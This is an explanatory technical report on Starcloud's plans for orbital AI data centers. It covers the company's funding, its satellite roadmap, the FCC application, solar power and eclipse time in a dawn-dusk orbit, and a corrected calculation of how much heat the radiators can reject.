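# How Starcloud plans to power, cool and protect data-center GPUs in orbit

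## What Starcloud is building

Starcloud is an American company that puts data-center computers on satellites. Philip Johnston, Ezra Feilden and Adi Oltean founded it in 2024 as Lumen Orbit and renamed it the following year. In November 2025 the company launched its first satellite, Starcloud-1, carrying an Nvidia H100, a type of chip widely used in AI data centers on Earth. It hopes to launch as many as 88,000 more satellites into low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km above the ground, and expects that computing there will eventually cost less than computing on Earth.

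Starcloud had 25 employees in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book*. It raised $170 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.1 billion (Sunil, 2026, *Starcloud raises $250 million for orbital data centers*). In August it raised another $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*).

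### What a chip needs, and why anyone would supply it in orbit

An H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor that does many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of AI models. GPUs are used for both training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often over weeks or months, until the model performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Much of the design of Starcloud's satellites depends on whether they are meant for training or inference.

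A GPU needs a lot of electricity and cooling, as well as a network that connects it to other GPUs and to customers. *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), the founders' plan, assumes server cabinets ("racks") that draw 120 kilowatts each, about as much as a hundred American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the building has to remove as fast as the racks produce it.

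Solar panels power the satellites. Their big advantage in orbit is a high capacity factor, which is the energy a plant produces over a period divided by what it would produce at constant full output. Lasers carry data to other satellites, which pass it to the ground. Heat is harder to remove because there is no air or water to carry it away. It has to leave through a radiator, a panel that loses heat by emitting infrared light. Rockets have to launch all this equipment, so engineers also track a satellite's specific power, its watts per kilogram.

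Radiation hardly affects data centers on the ground, but it is a problem in orbit. Some of the damage builds up over a component's life, and engineers measure it as total ionizing dose. A single particle can also cause a sudden fault, called a single-event effect, such as a flipped bit in memory or a short circuit that persists until the power is turned off.

In the 2024 white paper, Feilden and colleagues argue for building in orbit mainly because of delays on the ground. They write that large energy and infrastructure projects in Western countries often take a decade or more because of permits, rights of way, transmission lines and environmental reviews. A 5-gigawatt data center would need more electricity than the largest power plant in the United States produces. As an example of grid delays, they cite Elon Musk's company xAI, which temporarily ran its Memphis cluster on gas generators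 because the grid was not ready. The delays are real, and Europe has them too. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that grid queues and a shortage of land had pushed 63% of new European capacity outside the five established hubs. But both examples also show that builders usually respond by bringing their own generators or building elsewhere on the ground.

Delay and cost are separate arguments for computing in orbit. A customer facing years in a queue for a grid connection might pay extra to avoid the wait, so Starcloud could have a business even if it cost more than data centers on the ground. But Starcloud also expects to be cheaper once launch prices fall below the break-even launch price, the price per kilogram at which orbital and ground computing cost the same.

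Starcloud has chosen a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit. A satellite in this orbit passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, so it stays in sunlight almost all the time. The plane of the orbit turns once a year, which keeps it facing the Sun. Starcloud's *FCC Form 312*, a technical schedule for the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), lists sample orbits at altitudes of 600 and 850 km, where a satellite takes between 96 and 102 minutes to circle the Earth.

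### The satellites so far

Starcloud plans to get to its large fleet through a series of bigger and bigger satellites.

| Satellite | Power | Mass | Launch date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | about 1 kW | 60 kg | November 2, 2025 | Launched |
| Starcloud-2 | 8 kW | — | 2027 | Two satellites booked on shared rocket flights |
| Starcloud-3 | 200 kW | about 3 tons | 2029 or 2030, by Johnston's estimate | In design; needs SpaceX's Starship rocket |

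Starcloud-1 was about the size and weight of a dorm-room refrigerator, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Its power figure in the table is an estimate based on the H100, which draws up to 700 watts in its most powerful version, plus some power for the rest of the spacecraft. The satellite ran AI models in orbit and trained a small one.

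The launch of Starcloud-2 has been delayed. In the spring of 2026 the company was aiming for October of that year, with a payload of several GPUs, an Amazon server blade and a bitcoin miner, according to Trend Hunter's *Starcloud Raises $170m for Its Starcloud-2 Satellite*. In late May, SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites* quoted Johnston as saying the launch was eight months off. By August the date was 2027, and the plan was for two satellites, which will run inference for customers that include US government agencies. Johnston told SpaceNews that contracts already signed will pay for Starcloud-2, mostly because processing data for other spacecraft sells for 100 or even 1,000 times the usual price of a GPU-hour. That may well be true, but the big fleet is meant for a different market, so success with Starcloud-2 would be weak evidence that orbit can compete with data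 centers on the ground. As a side project, a prototype will travel to the Moon in 2028 on a spacecraft from the company Firefly, according to Boyle (2026), *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*.

Starcloud's business plan depends on the Starcloud-3 satellite. It would have 25 times the power of Starcloud-2 and about 67 watts per kilogram, compared with perhaps 17 for Starcloud-1. It also needs SpaceX's Starship, a rocket that does not yet carry customers' satellites. SpaceX plans to retire the much smaller Falcon 9 in 2028 and replace it with Starship, but as of August 2026 it had never flown the same Starship vehicle twice. Johnston expects Starship to take its first commercial payloads in 2029 or 2030. The Next Web quotes him as saying that if Starcloud could not book any SpaceX launches for 2029, "that will be challenging for us."

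Starcloud plans to use chips from Nvidia, which also invested in the August round. The two companies are working on the Nvidia Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, an orbital version of Nvidia's current generation of data-center hardware. Nvidia says the module's GPU has up to 25 times the H100's computing power for inference in space. In August, Johnston's engineers still had basic questions to settle: where to put the radiation shielding, how to get the hardware through a launch intact, and how hot the chip should run, which determines the size of the radiators. Starcloud hopes to fly the module in late 2028.

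On December 1, 2026, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, another space version of Vera Rubin, designed with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). SpaceX will use it in Starmind, its own planned fleet of computing satellites. Other companies' spacecraft may carry it too (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). SpaceX, which is Starcloud's launch provider and largest competitor, now also shares its chip supplier. Starcloud has ordered more than 50 laser terminals from SpaceX for its satellites as well. Johnston seems realistic about competing with SpaceX. He told SpaceNews that Starcloud's costs will stay above SpaceX's, and that he aims to undercut the large cloud companies instead.

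### From one structure to 88,000 satellites

Starcloud originally planned a single structure rather than a fleet. Its early investor pitch, *Data Centers in Space*, was about training large AI models in orbit, and the 2024 white paper describes a 5-gigawatt structure for doing so, with a solar array 4 km long and 4 km wide. Rockets would bring up containers of about 100 tons, each holding some 300 racks and drawing roughly 40 megawatts. Each container would dock to a central spine through a single port for power, data and coolant. Crews on the ground could send up replacements as containers failed or went out of date.

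Feilden and colleagues planned to build the data center in one piece because it was mainly for training. When thousands of GPUs train a model together, each works on a share of the calculation and they exchange results continually, so a slow connection anywhere holds up all of them. The plan therefore placed every container within a few hundred meters of the others. Inference would use leftover capacity.

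The 2026 plan is quite different. In its application to the FCC, Starcloud (2026) asks to operate up to 88,000 separate, functionally identical satellites at altitudes between 600 and 850 km. The application's opening sentence still describes a system to "train and operate" AI models, but an attachment, Starcloud's *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)*, rules out docking and any other maneuvers close to another spacecraft. A future system that needed them would require a separate authorization. Starcloud will not train models in space "anytime soon," Johnston has since told SpaceNews, "because that requires docking together a large structure."

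His second reason was a forecast, given without supporting figures, that training will make up less than 1% of AI workloads within five years. The first reason is enough on its own. Under the contract for laser terminals, a link between two satellites carries up to 25 gigabits per second, while Nvidia's H100 servers on the ground have a 400-gigabit network connection for each GPU. Training a large model across satellites over those laser links would leave most of the chips idle.

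Inference is much less demanding. At the white paper's figure of 120 kilowatts per rack, one 200-kilowatt satellite could power about a rack and a half. A single modern rack can hold a very large model, so the satellite can answer a request by itself. Johnston has in mind jobs that can tolerate a delay of 50 milliseconds or more, such as writing code, customer service and back-office work. He also says Starcloud has agreed to supply 10 gigawatts to Crusoe, a data-center builder, from the early 2030s, which would take 50,000 of the 200-kilowatt satellites.

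Breaking up the structure into separate satellites removes what was probably the hardest part of the original idea, assembling something kilometers wide in orbit. Each satellite can also start earning as soon as it reaches its orbit, and if one fails, the company loses only 200 kilowatts. One drawback is added mass. Feilden and colleagues estimated that fewer than 100 launches could carry the computers for 5 gigawatts, with about as many again for the panels and radiators. At 100 tons a launch, that makes 20,000 tons at most, or at least 250 watts per kilogram. At Starcloud-3's 67 watts per kilogram, the same 5 gigawatts would weigh 75,000 tons. That is nearly four times as much mass to launch for each watt, though some of the gap may only reflect a more cautious estimate.

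The other part is upkeep. The 2024 structure was to last at least ten years, with new containers along the way. The satellites in the FCC application have an estimated life of five years, and nobody will visit them for repairs. To keep 88,000 of them running, Starcloud would have to build and launch about 340 every week, indefinitely. Johnston's stated goal is 100 a week. At that rate the fleet would level off at around 26,000 satellites, or a little over 5 gigawatts. This is about what the white paper proposed in the first place, and a long way short of the 20 gigawatts that the company now advertises. (The full 88,000 would in fact supply 17.6 gigawatts at 200 kilowatts each, so "about 20" is generous.)

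### The FCC application

Starcloud does not yet have permission for the fleet. Its application is dated February 4, 2026, and the FCC accepted it for filing on March 13, according to Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026). Acceptance allows a review to begin but does not approve the application.

The FCC's main concern is radio spectrum, and Starcloud plans to use very little of it. Its satellites would communicate by laser through other companies' networks and keep radio as a backup. For that reason, Starcloud asked the FCC to waive two of its usual conditions, a deployment timetable and a surety bond, which is money an operator forfeits if it fails to build what it promised. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, sent the FCC comments on April 10. *SWF Filing* (2026) describes the application as one of several recent ones for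 orbital data centers. The American Astronomical Society (2026) filed comments three days later.

Debris is a harder problem than spectrum. Starcloud estimates that a satellite that lost propulsion at 850 km would take about 16 years to fall back to Earth. The company puts the chance of disposing of each satellite properly at 99% or better. At 99%, each generation of the 88,000-satellite fleet would leave 880 dead satellites in orbit. Starcloud is aiming for 99.9%, which would leave 88.

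On November 25, 2026, the FCC approved SpaceX's application for one million computing satellites. It was the first and, at that point, only approval of its kind, according to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026). The FCC held that effects on astronomy and the environment lie outside its jurisdiction, so objections on those grounds will probably not stop Starcloud either. Less favorably for Starcloud, the FCC gave SpaceX a timetable of one satellite by November 2033, half of the fleet by 2038 and all of it by 2040.

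## Solar power in near-constant sunlight

Starcloud expects computing in orbit to be cheap largely because its solar panels would produce power almost all the time. Exactly how much of the time they would produce power depends on the orbit.

### Why the orbit keeps facing the Sun

If Earth were a perfect sphere, the plane of a satellite's orbit would face the same stars all year. An orbit that faced the Sun in March would be edge-on to it by June, because Earth would have moved a quarter of the way around the Sun. The satellite would then pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit.

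But Earth's spin makes it bulge, so that its radius is about 21 km larger at the equator than at the poles. The extra mass tugs on a passing satellite. If the orbit leans a little away from the poles, this makes the whole plane turn slowly around Earth's axis, much as a leaning top wobbles while it spins. Engineers call this precession. For a circular orbit, Cooper and Nikas (2026), in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, give the rate as:

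rate = −(3/2) × n × J₂ × (R/a)² × cos i

Here n is the satellite's angular speed, J₂ is a measure of the bulge (about 0.00108), R is Earth's radius and a is the orbit's radius. The inclination, i, is the angle between the orbit and the equator. Seen from Earth, the Sun drifts eastward against the stars by 0.9856° a day, or a full circle in a year. The orbital plane turns at the same rate if its inclination is 97.8° at an altitude of 600 km, or about 98.8° at 850 km. Apart from small corrections, the satellite needs no fuel to keep its orbit turning with the Sun.

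Precession holds the orbital plane at a constant angle to the Sun's average position, but the operator chooses the angle. Starcloud's application specifies a "nominal 06:00 crossing time," meaning that the satellites cross the equator at six in the morning local solar time, and again on the other side of the planet at six in the evening. The plane therefore faces the Sun. With a noon crossing, the plane would be edge-on to the Sun and a satellite would spend more than a third of each orbit in the dark.

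According to Cooper and Nikas, a satellite at 550 km is in sunlight 95% of the time in a dawn-dusk orbit and 63% of the time in a noon orbit. The dawn-dusk orbit therefore provides about one and a half times the average power. Feilden and colleagues overstated the gain when they wrote that continuous sunlight "nearly doubles" average power compared with orbits that have a day and a night.

Starcloud says it chose altitudes of 600 to 850 km by weighing sunlight, radiation, drag, and access from launch sites. A higher satellite gets more sunlight because the Earth blocks less of its view of the Sun. It also meets less air, which matters for a spacecraft that is mostly thin panels. But a rocket can carry less to a higher orbit, and radiation increases quickly with altitude. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an independent assessment, estimates that the flow of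 trapped protons rises about tenfold for every 300 km.

Above about 1,400 km, a dawn-dusk orbit can avoid Earth's shadow all year. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), which proposes a different kind of orbital data center, uses an altitude of about 1,600 km for this reason. But that altitude lies inside the inner Van Allen belt, where Earth's magnetic field traps energetic protons, and a dead satellite there would take centuries to fall. Starcloud's lower range gives up constant sunlight but seems a reasonable compromise.

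### How much shadow is left

Each Starcloud satellite would go through roughly 1,000 to 1,400 eclipses a year. Johnston said in *Greetings, Earthlings*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that the satellites would be "never in Earth's eclipse," but Starcloud's debris report to the FCC mentions "rare eclipses."

Eclipses happen in this orbit because Earth's axis is tilted. The orbit turns around that axis, so it can follow the Sun's eastward drift but not its seasonal swing of 23.4° to the north and south. The orbit also leans about 8° away from the poles. Near one of the solstices the two angles add up, and the Sun is about 31° from the direction the orbit faces.

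Engineers describe this with the beta angle, β, which is the angle between the Sun and the plane of the orbit. It is 90° when the orbit faces the Sun squarely. For a satellite at height h, with c = R/(R + h), the share of each lap spent in shadow is:

share = (1/π) × arccos(√(1 − c²) / cos β)

If the fraction in the outer brackets is 1 or more, the satellite never enters the shadow. Turyshev (2026) uses the same formula in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. At 600 km, c is 0.914 and β falls to 58.8° at the worst time of year. The fraction is then 0.406/0.518, or 0.78, and its arccosine is 38.5°. Dividing that by 180° gives 21.4%, so the satellite then spends 20.7 minutes of a 96.7-minute orbit in darkness.

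Cooper and Nikas did this calculation for the whole year at both ends of Starcloud's range:

| | 600 km | 850 km |
|---|---|---|
| Days a year with eclipses | 92 | 68 |
| Longest eclipse | 20.7 minutes | 16.0 minutes |
| Total darkness per year | 379 hours | 204 hours |
| Share of the year in sunlight | 95.7% | 97.7% |

The formula also closely matches the eclipses of PROBA-2, a European solar observatory already flying in such an orbit at 725 km. PROBA-2 has eclipses for about 80 days from November to January, lasting up to 18 minutes, and the formula gives 80 days and 18.3 minutes. This agreement supports the formula's result for Starcloud.

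The white paper's capacity factor of more than 95% is therefore correct, though only barely at 600 km. But it is a yearly average, and the losses all come in one season. On the worst days, a satellite at 600 km would spend about five hours in darkness over about 15 eclipses.

The fleet's satellites would also have their eclipse season at the same time of year. If they cross the equator northward at 06:00, as Cooper and Nikas assume, that season falls around the December solstice. With the satellites spread evenly around their orbits, between 16% and 21% of the fleet would then be in the dark at any moment. Customers will presumably want as much computing in December as in June, so Starcloud could promise them only about 80% of its full capacity all year. It could cut the worst seasonal loss by about half by having half of the satellites cross northward at 18:00 instead, because their eclipses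 would come around the June solstice.

### What happens to the GPUs in the dark

Starcloud told the FCC that most of a satellite's power will go straight from the solar arrays to voltage regulators and then to the computers. The satellites will also carry small batteries, but these connect only to low-power systems, "not the primary computing payload." Under the design Starcloud describes, the GPUs would lose power in every eclipse.

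The regulators turn the arrays' varying output into the steady, much lower voltage that the chips need. Feilden and colleagues proposed high-voltage direct current to carry power from the arrays to the computers. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so the wires can be thinner. Delivering 200 kilowatts takes 2,000 amps at 100 volts but 250 amps at 800 volts. However, a higher voltage requires better insulation and more complicated converters. Turyshev estimates that conversion and wiring use up 5% to 12% of the arrays' output before it reaches the satellite's main power supply.

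Operators can predict eclipses, so a satellite could stop accepting requests shortly before one, finish those in progress and leave new ones to satellites in sunlight. A GPU's memory loses its contents without power, so the satellite would have to reload the AI model afterward, and each interruption would last somewhat longer than the eclipse. Such interruptions are tolerable for inference, where most requests take seconds or minutes, but a job that runs for days would have to save its progress up to 15 times a day.

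The hardware also cools during each eclipse and warms up afterward, which wears out solder joints. Over five years, a Starcloud satellite would go through roughly 5,000 to 7,000 of these cycles, compared with about 25,000 for a satellite in an ordinary low orbit.

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the satellites will need "very small batteries" as a buffer between the panels and the chips. This differs slightly from the description in the FCC application. A small buffer could only smooth out brief changes in demand.

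Running 200 kilowatts of equipment through a 20.7-minute eclipse would take 69 kilowatt-hours. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) assumes that an aging battery system can deliver 75 to 150 watt-hours per kilogram. Starcloud-3, which is supposed to weigh about 3 tons, would therefore need 460 to 920 kg of batteries. By Turyshev's method, its solar arrays would also have to be about 30% more powerful to recharge the batteries during the sunlit part of each orbit.

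The extra mass would add only about 4% more computing a year, so Starcloud is right to leave it out at today's launch prices. The choice is less clear if launches become cheap. Forethought assumes $25.6 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, or about $5 million for a 200-kilowatt satellite. Leaving that hardware idle 4.3% of the time wastes around $220,000 of it. At $100 per kilogram, launching the batteries would cost $46,000 to $92,000, and Starcloud would also have to pay for the batteries and the larger arrays. Together, these costs could roughly equal the $220,000.

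### How much more energy a panel produces in orbit

In 2024, Feilden and colleagues wrote that a solar array in space would generate "over 5 times" as much energy as the same array on Earth. They assumed a capacity factor of 95% in orbit and 24% on the ground, the median for American solar farms. They also assumed that peak output is 40% higher in space, where there is no atmosphere to weaken the sunlight. Together, these assumptions give a ratio of 0.95/0.24 × 1.4, or about 5.5.

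By 2026, Johnston was telling Sequoia Capital that a square meter of panel produces eight times as much energy in space as on the ground. The sunlight in orbit had not changed, so the higher figure implies a worse site on the ground, with a capacity factor of about 17%. The white paper puts northern Europe even lower, below 10%, but a company that wanted to run a data center on solar power would look for somewhere sunny. Forethought uses capacity factors of 28% and 32% for good off-grid sites, which would make a panel in orbit 4.2 to 4.8 times as productive. Its overall estimate is three to five times. Compared with good sites, the 2024 figure was a little high and Johnston's is much too high.

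Even 95% assumes that the panels always face the Sun directly, and Starcloud's satellites may not be able to do that. Johnston says they will be very long and need only one reaction wheel (a spinning wheel that turns a spacecraft), while most satellites have at least three. Gravity pulls slightly harder on the end nearer Earth, which keeps one end of a long satellite pointing toward Earth.

The simplest arrangement would be to lay the panels flat in the plane of the orbit, where they would also meet the thin air edge-on. But the Sun would then shine on them at an angle for much of the year, reducing their output in sunlight by about 5% on average and about 14% at the worst solstice. Together with the eclipses, this would lower the capacity factor to between 91% and 93%. Turning the satellite around its long axis could recover about half of the loss from the angle.

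### How large the arrays must be

In the white paper's 5-gigawatt design, solar cells cover 90% of the 4 km by 4 km array and turn 22% of the sunlight into electricity. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, so the output would be:

16,000,000 m² × 0.90 × 0.22 × 1,361 W/m² = 4.3 gigawatts

To reach 5 gigawatts, the sides would have to be 4.3 km long, a small difference that may just be rounding in "approximately 4 km". The larger problem is that the calculation assumes new panels and leaves out power losses between the panels and the chips. Turyshev includes those losses, along with aging and the power the rest of the spacecraft needs, and arrives at 5,640 square meters per megawatt of computing. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would need a square 5.3 km on each side.

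Under the white paper's assumptions, a new array for the 200-kilowatt Starcloud-3 would cover about 740 square meters, equal to a square about 27 meters on each side. Turyshev's figure gives about 1,130 square meters.

Starcloud's FCC application allows a rough check of the array's size. It gives the satellites' average cross-section as 0.221 square meters per kilogram, or 663 square meters for a 3-ton satellite. For a thin, flat object, the method Starcloud used gives about half the area of the largest face, so that face would measure about 1,300 square meters, including solar panels and radiators. If this is the Starcloud-3 design, its array could be considerably larger than 740 square meters, as it would have to be if the panels lose much of their output over time.

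### Thin cells and how they age

Feilden and colleagues proposed silicon cells less than 25 micrometers thick. They wrote that such cells produce more than 1,000 watts per kilogram, citing the website of Solestial, a company that makes solar cells for space. That figure is plausible for the cells alone. A square meter of silicon 25 micrometers thick weighs about 58 grams and would produce around 300 watts, so the cells could exceed 1,000 watts per kilogram even with contacts and a protective film added.

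A complete array also needs booms, hinges and cables, and these weigh far more than the silicon. Turyshev puts deployed arrays at 30 to 165 watts per kilogram. Forethought calculates 91 for SpaceX's Starlink V3 communications satellite and 189 for a stripped-down design that has not been built.

At 91 watts per kilogram, a 200-kilowatt array would weigh 2.2 tons. That would leave Starcloud-3 only 0.8 tons for its computers, radiators, shielding and everything else, so its planned mass seems to require much lighter arrays than SpaceX's.

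Radiation damages solar cells. Fast particles knock atoms out of place in a cell's crystal, and the resulting defects trap electric charge before it can reach the contacts. Most satellites protect their cells with a thin layer of glass, which adds mass. Feilden and colleagues expect to do without the glass because very thin silicon cells can anneal, meaning that at moderate temperatures enough atoms move back into place to repair much of the damage. A panel in near-constant sunlight stays warm, which should help with this repair, but silicon becomes less efficient as it heats up.

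How much output the panels lose each year has a large effect on their size. This table shows the starting area that would still supply 200 kilowatts after five years:

| Estimate | Loss per year | Output left after five years | Starting area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feilden and colleagues, 2024 | 0.15% | 99% | 750 m² |
| Johnston, 2026 ("a few percent," taken here as 3%) | 3% | 86% | 860 m² |
| Forethought, 2026 | 8% | 66% | 1,130 m² |

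Forethought gives flight results near both ends of this range. The solar cells on the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3 lost about 0.18% of their output a year over eight years, but they are triple-junction cells, which stack three light-absorbing layers and cost $50 to $100 per watt. Enough of them for Starcloud-3 would cost at least $10 million. Commercial silicon cells cost $0.20 to $0.50 per watt, or at most $100,000 for the satellite. But silicon cells with little protective glass lost 10% to 15% of their output in the first six months on small satellites at about 500 km. Radiation is stronger at Starcloud's altitudes.

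Both results are for conventional cells, so they don't show how well thin, self-annealing cells would hold up. But the white paper combines an aging rate typical of the expensive cells with a price of $0.03 per watt, its lowest figure for mass-produced silicon cells. Achieving both would require very effective annealing. Johnston's more recent estimate of "a few percent" is easier to believe, and he says Starcloud will install extra panels to make up for the loss.

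If Forethought's 8% is right, the array would have to start at about 303 kilowatts. At the Starlink V3's 91 watts per kilogram, it would weigh 3.3 tons, more than Starcloud-3 itself. Even the stripped-down design would weigh 1.6 tons, over half the satellite's weight.

The array also has to fold up for launch. Johnston wants to fit 50 satellites into each Starship and release them through a narrow slot in its side. Feilden and colleagues list three ways to pack the panels, all of which have flown before: folding them like an accordion, rolling them up, or stretching them across a frame that opens out. Very thin cells suit the first two because they can bend. The smallest array in the table would still have almost three times the area of the Starlink V3's array, which is 257 square meters. It would also have to open correctly with nobody there to free a stuck panel.

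## How much heat a radiator can reject

A GPU turns almost all its electricity into heat because it calculates by moving electric charge on and off billions of tiny switches, and every movement meets resistance. None of that energy is stored in the result. A satellite sends away only a tiny share of its power in laser and radio signals. The cooling system therefore has to remove about 700 watts of heat from an H100 that draws 700 watts, and would have to remove about 200 kilowatts from Starcloud-3.

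Most Earth-observing satellites give off between 500 and 2,000 watts, according to Cottingham's *ENAE 691 Satellite Design Thermal Control* (2023), a university lecture by a NASA engineer. Starcloud-1, at about 1 kilowatt, was within that range, but Starcloud-3 would have to get rid of at least 100 times as much heat as a typical satellite.

### Why radiation is the only way out

Heat travels in three ways. In conduction it passes between things that touch, and in convection a moving gas or liquid carries it away. In radiation, a warm object loses heat by emitting infrared light, which can cross empty space. A data center on the ground relies on conduction and convection to move heat from the chips into air or water and eventually into the atmosphere.

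Inside a satellite, heat can also move by conduction and flowing coolant. In McKinsey's interview *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston describes pumping coolant past the chips to collect their heat and carry it to the radiators. The radiators can release that heat only by radiation, because the vacuum outside has no material to conduct it or carry it away.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount of heat that a surface radiates:

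P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the area of the surface in square meters, and T is the surface's temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). The Stefan–Boltzmann constant, σ, is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of ideal thermal radiation that the surface emits. Because T is raised to the fourth power, a surface that is 10% hotter in kelvins radiates 46% more heat.

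A radiator's performance depends mostly on its own temperature and on the heat it picks up from the Sun and the Earth. The extreme cold of space, which supporters of orbital data centers often mention, matters less than it seems to. Deep space radiates heat back by the same law, but at about −270°C it returns only about three millionths of a watt per square meter. If it were a hundred degrees warmer, it would still return only about 6 watts per square meter.

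### The white paper's calculation

Feilden and colleagues worked out how much heat a panel one meter square could reject. They assumed that coolant would enter the radiator at 35°C and leave at 5°C, for an average of 20°C, or 293.15 kelvins. With a white coating of emissivity 0.92, each side of the panel emits:

0.92 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 293.15⁴ = 385 watts

Both sides together emit 770 watts. But the panel also absorbs heat. In the 2024 design the radiators lie in line with the solar arrays, so one side faces the Sun. The coating has an absorptivity of 0.09, meaning that it absorbs 9% of the sunlight and reflects the rest:

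0.09 × 1,366 = 123 watts

The Earth warms the panel in two ways. It reflects about 30% of the sunlight that hits it, and it emits infrared light of its own, which comes to 233 watts per square meter at the −20°C that Feilden and colleagues assume. They use a view factor of 0.25 to allow for the fact that the Earth takes up only part of the panel's view. Their figure for the Earth's contribution is:

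0.09 × 0.25 × (0.3 × 1,366 + 233) = 14 watts

That leaves 770 − 123 − 14, or 633 watts per square meter. The arithmetic is right, but the calculation accounts for the Earth's heat incorrectly.

The absorptivity of 0.09 applies only to sunlight. White paint reflects visible light but is almost black in the infrared, so it makes a good radiator coating. The Earth's heat arrives at much the same infrared wavelengths as the panel emits. Because a surface absorbs and emits equally well at any given wavelength, the panel absorbs 92% of that heat rather than 9%.

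The sum also counts the Earth's heat on only one side of the panel. A panel in the plane of the orbit is edge-on to the Earth, and the planet is in view from both sides. With both mistakes corrected, the calculation for the same panel is:

| | Watts per square meter |
|---|---|
| Emitted from both sides | 770 |
| Sunlight on one side | −123 |
| Earth's infrared: 2 × 0.92 × 0.25 × 233 | −107 |
| Reflected sunlight: 2 × 0.09 × 0.25 × 410 | −18 |
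| **Net heat rejected** | **522** |

The last deduction is probably too large, because the ground beneath a dawn-dusk orbit gets only weak, slanting sunlight and so reflects little. With no reflected sunlight, the panel would reject 540 watts, so the true figure should be between 522 and 540 watts. For sizing a radiator, 522 watts is the safer figure.

Standard references support the correction. Cottingham multiplies the Earth's infrared by emissivity and reflected sunlight by solar absorptivity, and NASA's chapter on thermal control for small spacecraft describes the same method. NASA's *Earth Orbit Environmental Heating*, a guideline for engineers, includes a worked example for a plate edge-on to the Earth at an altitude of 1,000 km. The view factor is 0.19, and 46 watts of the Earth's infrared fall on each square meter of one face. This is three times the white paper's total for both kinds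 of heat from the Earth, and Starcloud's satellites would fly lower, where they would receive more. The same geometry gives a view factor of 0.25 per side at 600 km, the bottom of Starcloud's range, and 0.21 at 850 km, the top. Feilden and colleagues therefore chose a sensible view factor for the bottom of the range, and a radiator at the top would reject about 20 watts more per square meter.

Correcting the mistake increases the required radiator area by about a fifth. For 200 kilowatts, it rises from about 320 to 380 square meters, or one and a half tennis courts. Feilden and colleagues wrote that the radiators would be less than half the size of the solar arrays. Using their own assumptions about the array, the corrected figure is just over half. The error is embarrassing in a company's founding document, but the design can accommodate the larger radiator.

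### Hotter radiators are smaller

Starcloud can make the radiators much smaller by running them hotter. The table shows the corrected calculation at three temperatures. The calculation leaves out the sunlight that warms the solar arrays, because the arrays radiate that heat from their own front and back.

| Radiator temperature | Emitted per m² | Net per m² | Area for 200 kW | Area for 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
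| 20°C | 770 W | 522 W | 380 m² | 9.6 km² |
| 60°C | 1,285 W | 1,037 W | 190 m² | 4.8 km² |
| 100°C | 2,023 W | 1,774 W | 110 m² | 2.8 km² |

Raising the radiator's temperature from 20°C to 60°C halves the area needed. The radiator emits only two-thirds more heat per square metre, but it absorbs the same amount from the Sun and the Earth, so the net heat it rejects doubles. The 5-gigawatt structure proposed in 2024 would need a square radiator 3.1 km on each side at 20°C, or 2.2 km at 60°C.

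The chips limit how hot the radiator can run without a heat pump. Forethought notes that modern GPUs slow down at around 83 to 85°C, and that the coolant in direct liquid cooling usually runs 15 to 25 degrees below the chip. It estimates the practical ceiling for coolant at perhaps 40 to 60°C. A radiator at 100°C would be hotter than the chips it was cooling, so it would need a heat pump, which uses power to move heat from a cooler fluid to a hotter one.

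The white paper's 20°C is therefore a cautious choice. At that temperature, each extra degree lets the radiator reject about 10 more watts per square meter, or reduces the area it needs by about 2%. This is why Johnston's engineers care so much about how hot the Vera Rubin module can run.

### Losses the simple formula leaves out

The formula treats a radiator as a flat plate at one temperature, with a fresh coating and nothing else nearby. Real radiators reject less heat than it predicts because their temperature varies across the surface, their coatings degrade, and they have other objects near them.

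#### Uneven temperature

Coolant flows through tubes, and heat has to spread from each tube into the panel around it, so the metal between the tubes is cooler than the coolant and radiates less. If the coolant averages 20°C but the panel's surface averages 10°C, the net heat rejected falls from 522 to 422 watts per square meter. The white paper's 30-degree drop in coolant temperature between inlet and outlet does not itself reduce heat rejection. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, so the hot end gains slightly more than the cold end loses.

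Designers can reduce the gap by adding tubes or using materials that conduct heat better, both of which affect the radiator's weight. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* uses sheets of graphite to spread the heat. In that design, a 2-by-3-meter panel rejects about 2 kilowatts, or 330 watts per square meter, while keeping the electronics at about 80°C. That is well below what the ideal formula gives even for a panel at 20°C.

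#### Coatings and how they age

The white paper's values for absorptivity and emissivity come from Henninger's *Solar Absorptance and Thermal Emittance of Some Common Spacecraft Thermal-Control Coatings* (1984), a NASA collection of laboratory measurements. They match the entry for a paint made from magnesium oxide and aluminum oxide, one of the most reflective on the list. Coatings in common use absorb more sunlight. The International Space Station's white coating, Z-93P, has an absorptivity of 0.15 and an emissivity of 0.90, according to HII's *AMCL Data Sheet* (2025). With those values, the panel at 20°C absorbs 205 watts of direct sunlight instead of 123, and its net output drops to 413 watts.

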